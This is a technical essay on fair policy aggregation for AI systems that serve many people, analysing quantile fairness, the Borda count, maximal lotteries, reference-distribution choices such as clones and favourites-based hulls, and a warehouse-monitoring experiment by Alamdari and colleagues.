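The difficulty comes from the number of dimensions. Each person approves the policies on one side of a flat cut, and the winner is on the approving side of as many cuts as possible. In the patrol example, the policies form a triangle, which a hundred cuts divide into at most 5,051 regions, few enough for a computer to check them all. The warehouse simulation has 1,215 dimensions, which makes too many regions to check. *Optimal Candidate Positioning in Multi-Issue Elections* (2025) relates a similar problem, choosing a candidate's platform, to finding a point that satisfies many linear conditions. It considers a fixed number of issues because the problem is hard when the number is unlimited.

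### The Borda count is hard to maximise but easy to approximate

Alamdari and colleagues also leave open how hard it is to find the policy with the highest Borda score. They suspect that it is NP-hard, because quantile functions are S-shaped and maximising a sum of S-shaped functions is hard in general. Their suspicion is correct, by a reduction from *maximum cut*, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

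Each vertex becomes a state with the actions "left" and "right", and the next state is random. Each edge becomes two people. One gets a reward of 1 when the policy chooses "left" at the first endpoint and 1 when it chooses "right" at the second, and the other gets the same rewards for the opposite actions. We again add a state with the actions "on" and "off". Choosing "on" gives each of these people a reward of 2, but a larger bloc wants "off". If the probability of "on" rose, the bloc would lose more Borda points than the others could gain, so the best policy always chooses "off".

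An edge person can then get a return of at most 2 out of a possible 4. In this range her quantile function is convex, with

$$F(0) = 0, \qquad F(1) = \tfrac{1}{12}, \qquad F(2) = \tfrac12.$$

A sum of convex functions reaches its maximum at a corner of the polytope, so some deterministic policy is best. That policy places every vertex on the left or the right. If an edge runs between the two groups, one person gets both wishes and the other gets neither, which adds 1/2 to the score. If an edge lies within a group, each person gets one wish, which adds 1/6. The best Borda policy therefore maximizes the number of edges between the groups, so finding it solves maximum cut.

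A good approximation is much easier. Suppose a policy $\pi_q$ is $q$-quantile fair, so that everyone's quantile is at least $q$. Its Borda score is then at least $qn$. No quantile exceeds 1, so no policy can score more than $n$. Hence

$$\frac{\text{Borda}(\pi_q)}{\max_\pi \text{Borda}(\pi)} \;\ge\; \frac{qn}{n} = q.$$

Alamdari and colleagues prove that the max-quantile rule always achieves at least $1/e$ of the best Borda score, apart from numerical error. In the patrol example, the long route guarantees 60% of the best score. It achieves 100% with Ann and Bob alone, but the ratio falls towards 60% as the majority for site A grows, so the bound can't be improved in general. The Borda winner doesn't guarantee a minimum quantile in return, since it can leave someone with a quantile of zero.

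### Integer programmes

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and standard software often solves practical instances of hard problems. Alamdari and colleagues write both rules as *mixed-integer linear programmes*, which are linear programmes where some variables must be whole numbers. For approval, they first compute the return $F_i^{-1}(\alpha)$ that each person needs. They then add a variable $a_i$ for each person, which is 1 if the programme counts that person's approval and 0 otherwise:

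$$\max \sum_i a_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad a_i\,F_i^{-1}(\alpha) \le \langle d, R_i\rangle \text{ for every } i, \quad d \in \mathcal{O}, \quad a_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

With normalised returns, setting $a_i = 0$ removes the condition on person $i$, because no return is negative. Solvers usually start by letting each $a_i$ take any value between 0 and 1. In the patrol example at $\alpha = 0.9$, the long route then counts as 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 of an approval from each person, or 1.5 in total. No fractional solution exceeds 1.5, so no policy can get two whole approvals, and a policy with one is optimal. If the fractional maximum, rounded down, is higher than the number of approvals for the best known policy, the solver fixes some $a_i$ to 0 or 1 and solves the resulting smaller problems.

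The Borda programme divides the range of normalised returns into steps of size $\varepsilon$, not to be confused with the margin in the veto core. It has a variable $a_{i,k}$ for each person and each step, which can be 1 only if person $i$'s return is at least $k\varepsilon$:

$$\max \sum_{i,k} a_{i,k}\big(F_i(k\varepsilon) - F_i((k-1)\varepsilon)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad a_{i,k}\,k\varepsilon \le \langle d, R_i\rangle, \quad d \in \mathcal{O}, \quad a_{i,k} \in \{0,1\}.$$

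For each person, the increments add up to the quantile of their return after rounding down to a multiple of $\varepsilon$. (One line of the published algorithm computes $F_i^{-1}(k\varepsilon)$ in advance, but the objective and the accompanying text require $F_i(k\varepsilon)$.)

The steps must be small. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the programme rounds the long route's return of 0.6 down to 0.5, which lowers its score to 0.83. Always visiting site A needs no rounding and scores 1, so the programme returns a policy that ignores either Ann or Bob. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it returns the long route. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that the result's Borda score may not be within a factor of $1-\varepsilon$ of the best. Smaller steps also require more variables. With ten people and steps of 0.01, the programme needs a thousand, compared with ten for approval.

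The Borda problem becomes convex, and therefore easy, if everyone gets at least the return at which their density of returns peaks. Above this return, every $F_i$ is concave, so the problem is to maximise a sum of concave functions over a convex set. Alamdari and colleagues use this case in their experiments. They check that some policy gives everyone their peak return, replace each $F_i$ with a concave piecewise linear function, and solve a linear programme. On the warehouse problems with ten people, every rule ran in under ten minutes once they had estimated the quantile functions.

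This shortcut can change the rule. Ann's and Bob's densities both peak at a return of 0.6, and only the long route gives each of them that much. With nine people against Bob, requiring everyone to get their peak return selects the long route, which scores 6. The true Borda winner ignores Bob's reward function and scores 9. The existence check doesn't detect this because it shows only that some policy meets the requirement, not that the best one does.

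### Why majority comparisons go in circles

A simpler idea is to choose the policy that beats every other policy in a head-to-head majority vote, called a *Condorcet winner*. One may not exist, even if each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose three people rank three policies in the orders X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Two of them prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so every policy loses to another.

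Voting over policies can produce cycles even in simple disputes. Suppose there is only one state, and three people each want a different one of three actions. The seemingly obvious compromise of taking each action a third of the time loses by two votes to one to an even split between any two of the actions, because the split raises two people's returns from 1/3 to 1/2. A policy that takes the three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0 and 0.4 beats an even split between the first two, but loses to an even split between the last two.

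Every policy loses a majority vote to some other policy. Dividing the most likely action's probability equally between the other two actions makes one person worse off and two better off. With a thousand people who each want a different action, the same kind of change wins 999 to 1. In the three-person case, the pure actions don't form a cycle, because any two of them tie when the third person is indifferent. Letting the AI mix actions made fair compromises possible, but it also lets any majority gain by moving probability away from someone else's preferred action.

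### Maximal lotteries

One response is to choose a lottery over the options instead of a single winner. Let the margin $M(y,y')$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$ minus the share who prefer $y'$ to $y$. A lottery $p$ is a *maximal lottery* if

$$\sum_{y,y'} p(y)\,q(y')\,M(y,y') \ge 0 \quad\text{for every lottery } q.$$

A lottery $p$ over options is maximal if an option drawn from it wins or ties on average against an option drawn from any other lottery. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it. Finding a maximal lottery means solving a two-player game in which each player names an option and receives the margin by which voters prefer it to the other player's option. For finitely many options, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists, and linear programming can find one.

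In the cycle of three rankings, the maximal lottery gives each option a probability of 1/3. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) argues that any single winner would arbitrarily favour one of three equally large groups. If instead 40% of people have the first ranking, 35% the second and 25% the third, the probabilities are 0.5 for X, 0.2 for Y and 0.3 for Z. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

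Maximal lotteries have other attractive properties. Adding an exact copy of an option doesn't change the probabilities of unrelated options, and a lottery that is maximal for each of two separate groups is also maximal for the groups combined. Vojnović cites a theorem that no other rule for choosing lotteries satisfies a particular pair of such consistency conditions. However, Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy can change the lottery, no matter how similar it is to the original option.

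Another argument for maximal lotteries is their guarantee on average reward. Suppose annotators' rewards lie between 0 and 1, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards multiplied by a reliability $\eta$. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and colleagues that, for large $\eta$, the highest possible average reward is at most about $\eta/2$ times what a maximal lottery achieves. No rule that receives one anonymous comparison per annotator can guarantee a smaller factor. For the standard reward-model fit with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the factor can be at least about $\eta$.

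*Nash learning from human feedback* applies maximal lotteries to language models. It trains a policy against versions of itself, without a reward model. The goal is a policy whose responses people prefer to any other policy's at least half the time.

Maximal lotteries do not protect a permanent minority. If sixty people want site A visited and forty want site B visited, site A is the Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery chooses it with probability 1. The randomisation is there to resolve cycles and does not share the AI among groups in proportion to their size. If three people each want a different action, all margins between those actions are zero, so every lottery over them is maximal, including the one that always takes the first person's action.

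We could instead hold the lottery over whole policies. In the three-person case, this is a version of the Colonel Blotto game, which Émile Borel posed in 1921. In its solution, the AI draws its three action probabilities so that each is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2/3 and they always add up to 1. It can do this by picking a random point on a sphere that sits over the circle inscribed in the triangle of policies, then projecting the point onto the triangle. If a rival policy takes person $i$'s action with probability $q_i$, that person prefers it to the drawn policy with probability at most $1.5\,q_i$. Since the $q_i$ add up to 1, the rival wins at most 1.5 of the three votes on average.

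But before the draw, this lottery gives everyone an expected return of 1/3, the same as the equal mixture, which loses to an even split between any two actions. If people judge the lottery by expected returns, as policy aggregation assumes, two of them would vote to replace it. A maximal lottery is undefeated only when people vote on the results of the draws. That makes more sense for a chatbot, whose users compare one response with another, than for a reservoir, where people compare what they can expect over many years.

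## Which policies should count in the comparison?

The fairness guarantees and most of the voting rules above depend on a person's quantile, the share of policies that are no better for her than the chosen one. This share depends on the *reference distribution*, which determines which policies we include and how heavily each one counts. Alamdari and colleagues spread it evenly over the volume of the occupancy polytope. Even this uniform distribution depends on how the designer lists the states and actions, because the list affects the polytope's shape. Two equally accurate descriptions of the same environment can therefore lead to different collective policies.

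### Copies of an action

Suppose site A has a north gate and a south gate, and the designer lists a visit through each gate as a separate action. Neither Ann nor Bob cares which gate the patrol uses, so the second action is an exact copy of the first. The triangle of policies becomes a tetrahedron with two corners for site A, one for site B and one for the long route.

The policies that are no better for Ann than the long route form a smaller tetrahedron at corner $b$. It covers 60% of each of the two edges to site A and the whole edge to $c$. The long route's quantile for Ann is therefore $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, down from 0.6. The policies that Bob likes better than the long route also form a tetrahedron at corner $b$, which covers 40% of each edge to site A. These policies make up $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ of the total, so the long route's quantile for Bob rises to 0.84.

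Ann now appears to be badly treated, and the max-quantile rule compensates her. If the AI visits site A with probability $x$ and otherwise takes the long route, the quantiles are

$$F_{\text{Ann}} = \frac{(0.6+0.4x)^3}{0.6} - \frac{(0.4x)^3}{0.096}, \qquad F_{\text{Bob}} = 1 - \frac{(0.4+0.6x)^3}{0.4} + \frac{(0.6x)^3}{0.144}.$$

They are equal, at about 0.58, when $x \approx 0.27$. The patrol now visits site A on 27% of days and takes the long route on the other 73%. Ann's return rises from 0.6 to 0.71 and Bob's falls from 0.6 to 0.44, although the sites, the patrol and the two people's preferences have not changed. The veto core also changes, because Ann now prefers 64% of policies to the long route and can therefore block it alone.

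Volume gives more weight to policies that visit site A more often, because it counts each way of dividing the visits between the gates as a separate policy. A policy that visits site A on 80% of days can use the north gate on anywhere from 0% to 80% of days, while a policy that visits it on 10% of days has an eighth of that range.

With $k$ gates, the long route's quantile is $0.6^k$ for Ann and $1-0.4^k$ for Bob. With a hundred gates, the patrol takes the long route only about one day in forty under the max-quantile rule and goes to site A on the other days.

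Irrelevant details in the states have a similar effect. Suppose the designer records the weather as one of a hundred equally likely types, and the weather affects neither the sites nor anyone's rewards. A policy can now choose different probabilities for each type. If we draw a policy uniformly, Ann's return is the average of her returns from a hundred policies drawn independently from the original triangle. This average has a mean of 0.533 and a standard deviation of about 0.02. The long route's quantile therefore rises from 0.6 to more than 0.99 for both people, and the quantile of the coin toss between the sites falls from 0.417 to about 0.05.

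With nine people against Bob, this changes the outcome under the Borda count, where Bob's preferences previously had no effect. With a hundred types of weather, the long route scores about 9.99, compared with 9 for always visiting site A, and Bob gets most of the benefit he would get from the compromise.

Adding a bad option can also change which policy is chosen. As shown earlier, adding the option to lock down site A, which is worth −1 to Ann and 0 to Bob, shifts relative utilitarianism towards site B. It also raises the long route's quantile to 0.92 for Ann and 0.84 for Bob, because many of the policies in the comparison now sometimes lock down the site. The max-quantile rule then sends the patrol to site B on about one day in ten. Quantiles don't depend on each person's units, but they are as sensitive to irrelevant options as the rescaled sum.

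### A high quantile with a low return

Copies are a problem when we compare Ann's quantile with Bob's. A quantile can also mislead when we look at one person alone. Suppose the AI has one state and 100 actions, and Ann values only one of them. If the AI takes it with probability $v$, her quantile is

$$F(v) = 1-(1-v)^{99}.$$

At $v = 0.05$, this is 0.994, so a policy that gives Ann 5% of her maximum return is better for her than about 99% of all policies. Even a policy that is better for her than all but one in a million gives her only about 13% of that maximum.

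The quantile is correct, but it compares the policy with very bad ones. A random policy spreads its probability over 100 actions and gives Ann 1% on average. Beating that would matter if the AI would otherwise choose its actions randomly, but nobody proposes to run a patrol or a reservoir at random.

This can harm people with narrow interests. Suppose Bob is equally happy with any of the other 99 actions, so his return is 1 minus Ann's. His quantile is $(1-v)^{99}$, and the max-quantile rule takes Ann's action with probability 0.7%, which gives each of them a quantile of one half. If there were only one action for each person, the rule would split the time equally.

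Sampling also becomes even less informative about policies that are good for Ann. Among 500,000 uniformly drawn policies, the best one for her typically gives her about 12% of her maximum.

### Weighting the copies

A version of the first problem arises in training reward models. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) introduces *robustness to approximate clones*, the requirement that adding near-duplicate responses should not significantly change the learned reward function. It shows that the standard form of RLHF, which fits the reward model by regularised maximum likelihood, fails this requirement. The uniform volume in *Policy Aggregation* has the same weakness.

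We can see why with the Borda count, which the standard fit reproduces in the simple case above. Suppose 70% of annotators rank three responses X, Y, Z and 30% rank them Y, Z, X. X wins an average of 1.4 comparisons per annotator, and Y wins 1.3. If we add a near-copy of Z, X beats the copy for 70% of annotators and rises to 2.1 wins. Y beats the copy for all annotators and rises to 2.3, so the reward model now scores Y above X.

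Procaccia and colleagues propose a *weighted* maximum likelihood fit, in which each response's weight depends on how similar it is to the others. They prove that this makes the algorithm robust to approximate clones. In the example, giving Z and its copy half the weight each restores the original 1.4 and 1.3.

The philosopher William MacAskill reached a similar solution in his work on moral uncertainty, which treats moral theories as voters and uses the Borda count to choose an action. Splitting an action into trivially different versions, such as donating with the left or the right hand, changes the scores. MacAskill therefore scores an action by the total *measure* of the actions it beats instead of their number. When an action is split into two versions, they divide its measure between them.

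The measure has to give policies that differ only in how they use the copies the same total as before the copy, and volume does not. In a single state, we can do this exactly. To draw a policy uniformly, we can draw an independent exponential random number for each action and divide each number by the total. Two gates give site A the sum of two such numbers, which is why it gets too much weight. If we instead draw each gate's number from a gamma distribution with shape 1/2, their sum has the same distribution as one exponential number. Ann's and Bob's quantiles then return to what they were before the copy.

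This works well for exact copies, which a designer can recognise because they give everyone the same rewards and lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. For near-copies, the designer must judge how similar two actions have to be to count as copies. How to apply the weights is also less obvious when copies of whole sequences of actions are spread over many states. And removing copies doesn't help Ann if none of the 100 actions are copies, for instance because a third person cares about the differences between them.

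### Comparing a policy with people's favourites

*Fair Reinforcement Learning for Just AI*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, gives an algorithm for quantile fairness that is meant to work in large environments. According to its abstract, the existing method requires every transition probability and solves linear programmes whose size grows with the number of states and actions. Papernotes' machine-written summary says that the paper also changes the reference distribution. The summary may contain errors, but we can check its main claims about the new distribution directly.

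The summary's reason for the change is that, in some environments, policies that give a person more than a trivial return take up a share of the volume that shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows. Quantile fairness then requires almost nothing unless $q$ is exponentially close to 1, and uniform sampling would need exponentially many policies to find a good one. The example with 100 actions shows the same effect in a single state as the number of actions grows.

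The new comparison set starts from each person's own optimal policy, $\pi_i^*$. It represents every policy only by the list of returns that it gives the $n$ people,

$$\Phi(\pi) = \big(J_1(\pi), \dots, J_n(\pi)\big),$$

and takes all mixtures of the favourites:

$$K^* = \text{conv}\{\Phi(\pi_1^*), \dots, \Phi(\pi_n^*)\}.$$

Here "conv" means the *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains the points. A person's quantile is now a share of $K^*$ rather than of the occupancy polytope.

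The uniform volume compares a policy with random behaviour, while $K^*$ changes the moral idea by comparing it with random divisions of power, in which each person's favourite policy is in force for some share of the time. This comparison is closer to the original quantile test for dividing an inheritance, and it seems to give a person a more reasonable standard for judging her treatment.

The collective policy doesn't have to be a mixture of favourites. In the patrol example, $K^*$ is the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the long route lies above it at (0.6, 0.6). Ann's return is spread evenly between 0 and 1 along this line, so her quantile equals her return, and the max-quantile rule still selects the long route.

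For any two people whose favourites differ for both of them, $K^*$ is a line segment, and a person's quantile between its ends is

$$\frac{J_i(\pi) - J_i(\pi_j^*)}{J_i(\pi_i^*) - J_i(\pi_j^*)},$$

where $j$ is the other person. Making the lower of these fractions as high as possible, with the usual tie-break for Pareto optimality, gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with a particular disagreement point, the return that each person would get if the other had complete control. So for two people, a rule that began as a form of voting is the same as a familiar bargaining solution.

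Papernotes reports a theorem that some policy gives everyone a quantile of at least $1/e$ on $K^*$ and at least $1/n$ of their maximum return. The centroid of $K^*$ satisfies both bounds. Its quantile is at least $1/e$ for each person by the same argument as before. For the second bound, the value of any linear function at the centroid of a $d$-dimensional convex body is at least $1/(d+1)$ of the way from the function's lowest value on the body to its highest. Since $K^*$ is the hull of $n$ points, it has at most $n-1$ dimensions, which gives $1/n$.

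The second guarantee belongs to the centroid, and the max-quantile rule does not always meet it. A quantile of at least $1/e$ guarantees only a normalised return of

$$1-\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)^{1/(n-1)},$$

which is about 5% for ten people, half of what the centroid gives. The important change is that this bound depends on the number of people and no longer on the number of actions. If a hundred people each want a different one of a hundred actions, $K^*$ contains the same mixtures as the full polytope, and 5% of the maximum again beats about 99% of them. In that case, however, 5% is five times an equal share, so calling it a good result for that person is more reasonable.

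### Finding the policy by repeated training

The algorithm uses ordinary reinforcement learning as an *oracle*, a procedure it can call regardless of how that procedure works. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025), by Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, similarly assumes that a standard algorithm can find an optimal policy for any single reward function. The paper uses such oracles to maximise the reward of the worst-off group when people belong to many overlapping groups, possibly exponentially many.

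In Papernotes' account, the ICLR algorithm first trains one policy for each person and measures each policy's return under every person's reward function. For ten people, this means ten training runs and a table of a hundred returns. The table describes $K^*$ completely, whatever the size of the environment.

Next, the algorithm samples from $K^*$. If no row of the table is a weighted sum of the others, $K^*$ is a simplex with $n$ corners (a triangle when $n = 3$). The algorithm then draws $n$ independent exponential random numbers, divides them by their total and uses the results as weights on the favourites. If some row is a weighted sum of the others, it uses a slower random walk inside $K^*$ instead. It then sorts the sampled returns for person $i$ to estimate $v_i$, the return she needs to reach a given quantile $q$.

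The last step looks for a policy that gives everyone at least $v_i$. Alamdari and colleagues solve a linear programme here. The new algorithm instead uses *multiplicative weights*, a method that repeatedly raises the weights of unsatisfied conditions. In each round $t$, it trains a policy $\pi^t$ to maximise

$$\sum_i (w_i + u)\,J_i(\pi),$$

where $w_i$ is person $i$'s current weight and $u$ is a weight on the total welfare. This is an ordinary problem with a single reward function. The algorithm then updates each person's weight to

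$$w_i\, e^{\eta\,(v_i - J_i(\pi^t))},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. People who got less than they need gain weight, and people who got more lose weight. The output is an equal mixture of the policies from all the rounds.

The mixture works even though no single set of weights did. In the lopsided patrol, the long route is worth 0.8 to Ann and 0.4 to Bob. The fair policy on $K^*$ is the Kalai–Smorodinsky mixture from before, which takes the long route on 5/7 of days and is worth 0.57 to each of them.

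Suppose we set both targets to 0.57, start with equal weights, use $\eta = 0.1$ and leave out the welfare condition. The long route is optimal while Ann's weight is more than 3/4 of Bob's. Each round of the long route multiplies the ratio of her weight to his by $e^{-0.04}$, because Ann gets 0.4 more than Bob. Each round of site B multiplies it by $e^{0.1}$. The optimiser returns the long route eight times and then site B once. It then repeats a seven-round cycle, with five rounds of the long route and two of site B. The average over the cycle equals the fair mixture.

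The general argument is similar. Suppose some policy meets everyone's target. The policy trained in each round is optimal for the current weights, so its weighted sum of returns is at least the weighted sum of the targets, and the weighted average shortfall can't be positive. If one person's shortfall stayed large on average, her weight would grow exponentially until her shortfall made the weighted average positive. That can't happen, so her average shortfall must shrink.

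Papernotes gives the number of rounds as $\log(n+1)/\varepsilon^2$, where $n+1$ is the number of weights, one for each person and one for the welfare condition. It states the guarantee as a quantile of at least $q-\varepsilon$, but the argument above limits the shortfall in return, not in quantile. If returns on $K^*$ range from 0 to 1, losing $\varepsilon$ in return can lower a person's quantile by up to $(n-1)\varepsilon$, so the algorithm may need a smaller $\varepsilon$ as the number of people grows.

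The number of rounds doesn't depend on the size of the environment, which is an advantage over the linear programme. But each round is a complete training run. For ten people, the formula gives about 240 rounds at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 24,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The algorithm also repeats the procedure while it searches for the highest possible $q$ and the highest total welfare. This much training is practical for a small simulation but probably not for a large language model, unless each round can start from the policy of the previous one.

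To follow the mixture, the AI can draw one of the stored policies at random and keep to it, which gives everyone the mixture's expected return. In the lopsided patrol, this means a 2/7 chance that Ann gets nothing in every period. Drawing a new policy every day would spread the outcomes more evenly. This works with a single state, but with several states it averages action probabilities instead of occupancy measures, which changes people's returns and could leave someone below her target.

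### What happens when the people change

The comparison with favourites solves the problems we started with. If nobody cares which gate the patrol uses, both gates give the same returns, so listing them separately has no effect on $K^*$. The same is true of the weather. Locking down site A is nobody's favourite, so it has no effect either. With 100 actions, Ann and Bob share the time equally, even though she wants one action and he is happy with any of the other 99.

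But $K^*$ depends on who takes part. Suppose Dora joins Ann and Bob and wants only the lockdown. Her favourite policy gives Ann −1 and becomes the third corner of $K^*$. The long route's quantile then rises from 0.6 to 0.92 for Ann and to 0.84 for Bob, the same values as with the full polytope.

One argument for letting the comparison depend on the people is that three people who share one AI should each expect less than two would, just as three heirs each get less of an inheritance than two would. But Ann's quantile has risen so much because Dora's favourite policy is especially bad for Ann. A newcomer whose favourite policy harms the others makes them look well treated.

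The comparison can also depend on how the training algorithm breaks ties. Suppose a second road to site B passes site A. Taking it gives Bob his full reward of 1 and gives Ann 0.5. Bob is indifferent between the two roads, so training on his reward function could produce a policy that takes either one.

| Policy that represents Bob | Ann's return under the max-quantile rule | Bob's return |
|---|---|---|
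| The direct road, worth 0 to Ann | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| The road past site A, worth 0.5 to Ann | 0.75 | 0.50 |

In both cases, the best policies mix site A with the road past it, so only the comparison has changed. Papernotes mentions a result that allows the points for people's favourites to be adjusted so that each is a corner of $K^*$. This doesn't settle the choice here, because Bob's point is a corner either way. The designer could always break ties in favour of other people, but Bob would then lose a quarter of his return because one of his favourite policies happens to suit Ann. The designer should choose the tie-break deliberately rather than leave it to the random start of a training run.

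People with nearly identical reward functions cause a bigger problem. Suppose that in the original patrol, $m$ people want site A visited, Bob wants site B visited, and site A has $m$ gates. If nobody cares about the gates, all $m$ people's favourite policies give the same returns, $K^*$ is a line segment, and the max-quantile rule selects the policy that takes the long route every day.

If each of the $m$ people prefers a different gate by a tiny amount, their favourites become $m$ separate corners that are very close together. The volume of $K^*$ is tiny, but this doesn't affect the quantiles, because a quantile is a share of that volume. The quantile of a return of $v$ is now approximately $v^m$ for a person who wants site A visited and $1-(1-v)^m$ for Bob.

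| People who want site A visited | Days at site A | Return for each of them | Bob's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 41% | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 85% | 0.94 | 0.09 |

With nine people, a preference about gates that is too weak to matter to any of them lowers Bob's return from 0.6 to 0.09. An aggregation method that was robust to approximate clones would not allow such a large drop. Removing duplicate actions doesn't prevent the drop, because the clones here are people's favourite policies.

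Papernotes says that reward functions estimated from noisy data almost always make the favourites' returns linearly independent, so the fast sampler is nearly always available. This is doubtful when many people agree, because small errors in their reward functions often leave the same policy optimal for all of them. But when people are nearly indifferent between several policies, estimation errors can give them different favourites. In the gate example, noise alone could then determine whether Bob gets 0.6 or 0.09.

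One fix is to use the fast sampler in every case. It draws a random weight for each person, including people whose favourites give identical returns, without sampling evenly from $K^*$. Nine people who agree exactly then get almost the same quantiles as nine who disagree slightly about gates, so the jump disappears. The guarantees of $1/e$ and $1/n$ still hold, because giving everyone's favourite equal weight achieves both.

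The drawback is that Bob gets 0.09 in either case, much less than the 0.245 that the veto core guarantees him against nine people, ignoring its margin. A designer could instead follow Procaccia and colleagues and have near-identical favourites share a single weight, which would give Bob 0.6. This is clearly right for two gates to the same site, but it is much harder to justify for nine people, who each have a claim of their own even when they all want the same thing.

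## What the experiments show

The patrol example has one state and two people, so it cannot show which differences between rules matter in a larger environment. The main test of the volume-based rules is still a simulation by Alamdari and colleagues, which compared six rules in an environment with 243 states and up to ten people.

### The warehouse environment

An AI looks after five warehouses. Each is normal, risky or in an incident, so there are $3^5 = 243$ states. At every step, the AI monitors one warehouse or does nothing. A monitored warehouse is normal at the next step. An unmonitored one may go from normal to risky or from risky to an incident, with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.8, and an incident lasts until the AI monitors that warehouse. Alamdari and colleagues adapted the environment from work by D'Amour and colleagues on allocating limited attention, with food inspection and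 pest control in mind.

Each person $i$ has a list $L_i$ of the warehouses they care about, and the reward function

$$R_i(s,a) = -\mathbb{1}[a \text{ monitors a warehouse}] \;-\; \rho_i \sum_{j \in L_i} w_j\,\mathbb{1}[j \text{ has an incident and } a \text{ does not monitor } j].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so monitoring lowers everyone's reward by 1. The penalty $w_j$ for an unattended incident is between 100 and 250 and is the same for everyone. The factor $\rho_i$ is the person's own scale, drawn at random between 0.25 and the number of people. With five people who each care about one warehouse, an unattended incident might lower one person's reward by 25 per step and another's by 1,250.

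The conflict between people is fairly mild. The AI can serve someone who cares about a single warehouse by waiting for an incident there and responding at once, since an immediate response incurs no penalty. A warehouse then needs a visit about once every four steps. Five warehouses together need about 1.2 visits per step, and the AI can make only one.

In the first of two scenarios, five people each care about a different warehouse. In the second, ten people each care about a random subset of those five warehouses. Alamdari and colleagues generated ten random instances and averaged the results. They gave every rule the exact reward functions and transition probabilities.

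### Results for the six rules

Two measures summarise how a policy treats the group, both computed from normalised returns. The *Gini index* measures inequality:

$$\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |J_i - J_j|}{2n\sum_i J_i}.$$

The first measure, the Gini index, is 0 when everyone has the same return and $1 - 1/n$ when one person has everything. The second is Nash welfare, computed here as the geometric mean of the returns, $(\prod_i J_i)^{1/n}$, which rises when people get more and falls sharply when anyone gets close to nothing.

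In the patrol example, an even mixture of site A and the long route gives Ann 0.8 and Bob 0.3, so the Gini index is 0.23 and Nash welfare is 0.49. The long route alone has a Gini index of 0 and Nash welfare of 0.6. A coin toss between the two sites is worse for both people than the long route, but its Gini index is also 0, and only its Nash welfare differs.

The table gives the average results, with standard errors in brackets. The first two rules use raw returns.

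| Rule | Gini, five people | Nash welfare, five people | Gini, ten people | Nash welfare, ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.439 (0.009) | 0.050 (0.017) | 0.202 (0.018) | 0.574 (0.047) |
| Highest minimum | 0.286 (0.030) | 0.221 (0.072) | 0.213 (0.021) | 0.466 (0.058) |
| 0.8-approval | 0.123 (0.005) | 0.519 (0.005) | 0.135 (0.004) | 0.674 (0.020) |
| 0.9-approval | 0.079 (0.006) | 0.529 (0.005) | 0.126 (0.003) | 0.675 (0.021) |
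| Borda count | 0.023 (0.002) | 0.536 (0.006) | 0.103 (0.008) | 0.680 (0.026) |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 (0.002) | 0.536 (0.006) | 0.063 (0.007) | 0.647 (0.023) |

The plain sum treats people very unequally in the five-person scenario. Its average Gini index is above 0.4, the value it would have if the AI gave two people nothing and the other three equal returns. Alamdari and colleagues also mention plurality, which they leave out of their plots. It serves one randomly selected person perfectly and ignores almost everyone else.

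The differences among the volume-based rules are smaller. With five people, the max-quantile rule and the Borda count are practically tied. With ten, the max-quantile rule clearly produces the most equal outcomes, but its Nash welfare is the lowest of the four. Alamdari and colleagues conclude that quantile fairness is especially appealing, which is reasonable for someone who cares mainly about equality. The Borda count has the highest Nash welfare, though its lead over the approval rules is well within the standard errors.

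The size of the returns in the five-person scenario is puzzling. Suppose the AI visits the warehouses in rotation and both transition probabilities are 0.65. After a visit, a warehouse cannot have an incident for two steps. It has one with probability 0.42 on the third step and 0.72 on the fourth, and the AI visits again on the fifth. Unattended incidents therefore take up about 23% of steps, and everyone's long-run normalised return is about 0.77. Even an AI that chose one of its six actions at random at every step would give each person about 0.51.

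The max-quantile rule is supposed to return a Pareto optimal policy, yet its reported Nash welfare of 0.54 is barely above that of random behaviour and far below that of the rotation. Very heavy discounting might explain this, or the program may differ from the printed description. The order of the six rules is probably still informative, because all of them ran in the same program, but the numbers are a poor guide to how well any of these rules can work for people.

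### A comparison on unequal scales

The first two rules in the table were bound to look unfair, because they depend on the scales of the reward functions, and Alamdari and colleagues scored the outcomes on normalised returns, which remove those scales. The scales differed at random by a factor of up to 20 with five people and 40 with ten.

Maximising the plain sum favours whoever has large numbers, as it did in the patrol example. Maximising the lowest raw return favoured people with small numbers in that example, but here it also favours those with large numbers, because the rewards are losses. Suppose one person loses 25 per step from an unattended incident and another loses 1,250. If the AI neglects the first person completely, she loses about 25 per step. The second loses that much on average if his warehouse has an unattended incident on 2% of steps. Until the AI gets his incidents down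 to that level, he counts as the worse-off of the two, however badly it treats her.

The experiment confirms that scale matters, which the argument against the plain sum had already established. It doesn't show whether volume-based rules do better than other rules that ignore scale, because Alamdari and colleagues didn't run relative utilitarianism, the Nash bargaining solution or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They could have done so easily, since they normalise everyone's returns elsewhere in the paper.

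We can infer how one of these baselines, the Nash bargaining solution, would have performed. If each person's worst return is the disagreement point, it maximises the product of normalised returns, so it has the highest possible Nash welfare in every instance. Its average Nash welfare would have been at least 0.680 with ten people and at least 0.536 with five, and none of the volume-based rules could have beaten it on this measure.

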